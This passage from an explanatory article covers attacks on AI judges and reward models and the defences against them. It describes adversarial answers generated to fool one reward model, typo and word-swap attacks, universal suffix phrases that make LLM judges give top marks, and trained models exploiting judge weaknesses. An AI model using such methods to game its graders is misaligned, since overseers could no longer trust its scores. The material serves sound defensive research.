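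Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. People liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones, because the story model could generate sentences until one passed. A threshold this strict wouldn't suit a judge that grades someone's only answer, because it would reject a quarter of the good answers.

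The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each attack had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that a character's father had already died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found failures that described injuries directly. They later concluded that they had fallen well short of their aim of building a filter that never let an injury through. They also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits.

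### Automatic attacks

Bukharin and colleagues replaced the contractors with a language model. They trained it to write answers that one reward model, $R_1$, scored highly and another, $R_2$, scored very low. As long as $R_1$ scored the answer above its average for ordinary answers, the attacking model's reward was

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a low score from $R_2$ counts. A large disagreement suggests that $R_1$ has made a mistake. To check, four people compared a sample of these answers with ordinary ones. For the three large reward models under attack, they agreed that the highly scored answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One model rewarded answers that just repeated the prompt, and another rewarded answers without punctuation, so a list of tricks that fool one judge may miss the weaknesses of another.

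They then retrained smaller reward models on about 1,000 of these attacks, each paired with a good ordinary answer. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. A model trained with the new judge kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional judge. The process took about three times as much computing. Adding more attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method also misses any weakness that $R_1$ and $R_2$ share.

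Protection against one kind of attack may not extend to others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model against different attacks. In three of the four tests, a program edited a worse response to make it outscore a better one, trying up to 256 variants at each of up to 512 steps. The fourth test inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response and counted any rise in score as a success. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

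| Training | Typos and word shuffling | Swaps guided by the judge's internals | Natural-looking word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Typos and word shuffling | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Unrelated sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several attacks combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

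Combined training worked best overall and only slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Natural-looking word swaps still succeeded almost every time, but the average attack needed 83 steps, up from 49. Some of those successes may not be mistakes by the judge, because hundreds of word changes can alter a response's meaning.

Tamber and colleagues also used larger versions of these judges to train chat models. Models trained with the combined judge at its medium setting won about 46% of comparisons against models trained with the standard judge and lost 40–43%. Gemini 3 Flash picked the winners, so this modest advantage depends on another language model's judgement.

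### Paraphrases and the cost of ignoring style

A developer can also train a judge to give paraphrases the same score. Wu and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the score $s$ of a response and the score $\tilde{s}$ of its paraphrase:

$$\mathcal{L} = (s - y)^2 + \alpha\,(s - \tilde{s})^2$$

Here $y$ is the human rating and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows accuracy without and then with the penalty.

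| Questions | Original wording | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

On difficult chat questions, training with the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered wording, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original questions. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the originals overstates quality because models may have overfitted to that test. In support of this, when each judge chose the best of 64 answers, another language model generally preferred the choices of the judge trained with the penalty.

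Tamber and colleagues found much less benefit from paraphrase training. This may be because Wu and colleagues tested judges with fixed alterations, while Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that fooled each particular judge. Training a judge to ignore ordinary variation in wording may not protect it much against such a search.

A simpler option is to leave the judge unchanged and average its scores over several paraphrases. If wording shifts each score randomly, averaging four independent scores halves the typical error. Rewording can also remove a phrase that a model has learned to exploit, as in the experiment where rephrasing cancelled much of a trained model's gain in reward. But averaging can't remove a shift that all the paraphrases share, which can happen if the model that writes them always sounds confident.

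Penalizing a judge for scoring paraphrases differently can also teach it to ignore real differences. If a paraphrase turns "The drug probably works" into the stronger claim "The drug works", the judge avoids the penalty only by giving both the same score, so it learns to ignore hedging. A judge of helpfulness could similarly learn to ignore whether an explanation is clear. Developers can guard against this by including pairs that differ only in a hedge, such as "probably" or "in some patients", and checking that the judge still scores them differently.

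### Scoring separately or in pairs

A judge can be more sensitive to style when it compares two answers directly than when it scores each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two answers each of four models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference flipped about 35% of the time with direct comparison, but only about 9% of the time with separate scoring. Some rewrites may have improved the answer, but both methods were tested on the same rewrites, so this can't easily explain the gap.

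One reason may be that direct comparison pushes a judge to pick a winner. When two responses followed their formatting instructions equally well, judges gave them equal scores in 85–93% of pairs when scoring each response separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the average scores of two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. The same models still picked winners when they compared the answers, and the winner often changed when they repeated the comparison.

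An older paper, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024), found the opposite for a different kind of attack, which direct comparison resisted better than separate scoring. Raina and colleagues used a small model to search for short phrases that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. The same phrases made larger models, including ChatGPT, give top marks regardless of the text. Perhaps a meaningless ending is easier to notice next to a normal answer, whereas a confident tone makes an answer look better. Neither method is safer in general, so a developer who expects both kinds of attack could use both methods and have people check the cases where the results disagree.

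### Several judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes on the main test, by the formula for correlated judges in the previous section.

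| Test | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the main set, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and asking for written reasoning made their mistakes more alike. The judges were especially likely to label pairs as contradictions when most people did not, so agreement among several models is weak evidence that two statements conflict.

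Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous pairs, and the models' reading of some may be as reasonable as that of most people. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges together were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Using only the best judge instead requires human labels to identify it.

Disagreement between judges is more useful as a warning. For ordinary answers, Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation between quality and disagreement between two reward models (−0.05). For answers written to fool one of the models, greater disagreement was strongly correlated with lower quality (−0.70). A developer could have a person check answers with unusually large disagreements, though this would miss mistakes that the judges share.

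### Separate claims and outside evidence

Scoring each claim separately prevents a high average from hiding a bad claim. If 19 claims in a text score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the average is still 0.905, but the separate scores show which claim is bad. Restating each claim plainly can also remove flattery and padding. The Claude judge that scored the autoencoders' descriptions worked this way, although that experiment did not test whether this made the judge harder to fool.

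Splitting text into claims creates its own problems. False alarms add up over many claims, just as they do over many pairs. A judge that reads one claim at a time misses conflicts between claims, so someone still has to check the whole set. The model that splits the text may also drop words like "probably".

Requiring evidence lets the judge rely on more than a sentence's wording. Evidence made the largest GPT-2 much more accurate in Lee and colleagues' fact-checking tests. But it is not enough by itself, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer even when given the correct one. Evidence also helps less if the model being graded can choose or invent it, so it should come from a source the model does not control.

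### Why a fixed judge needs new labels

Retraining a judge removes its known weaknesses. If the judge then stays unchanged while another model trains on its scores, that model can find others. Bukharin and colleagues stopped retraining after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, but a different attack might have succeeded.

Fresh human labels can correct the judge during training, but they may be expensive. Egashira and colleagues restored stalled progress by using a correct checker for one training step in ten, but their checker was a program. If people checked one step in ten instead, a run of 1,000 steps with 64 answers each would need 6,400 labels. An expert needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and at that rate the labels would take about 530 to 1,600 hours.

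It costs far less to label 50 highly scored answers at intervals and stop training if they get worse. With only 50 answers, a change of less than about 17 points could be chance, so this check will reveal a collapse but not a slow decline. Pooling several samples makes a slow decline easier to see. Adding the labelled failures to the judge's training data helps it improve, but the developer then needs new examples for testing, because success on the old ones may only show that the judge has memorised them.
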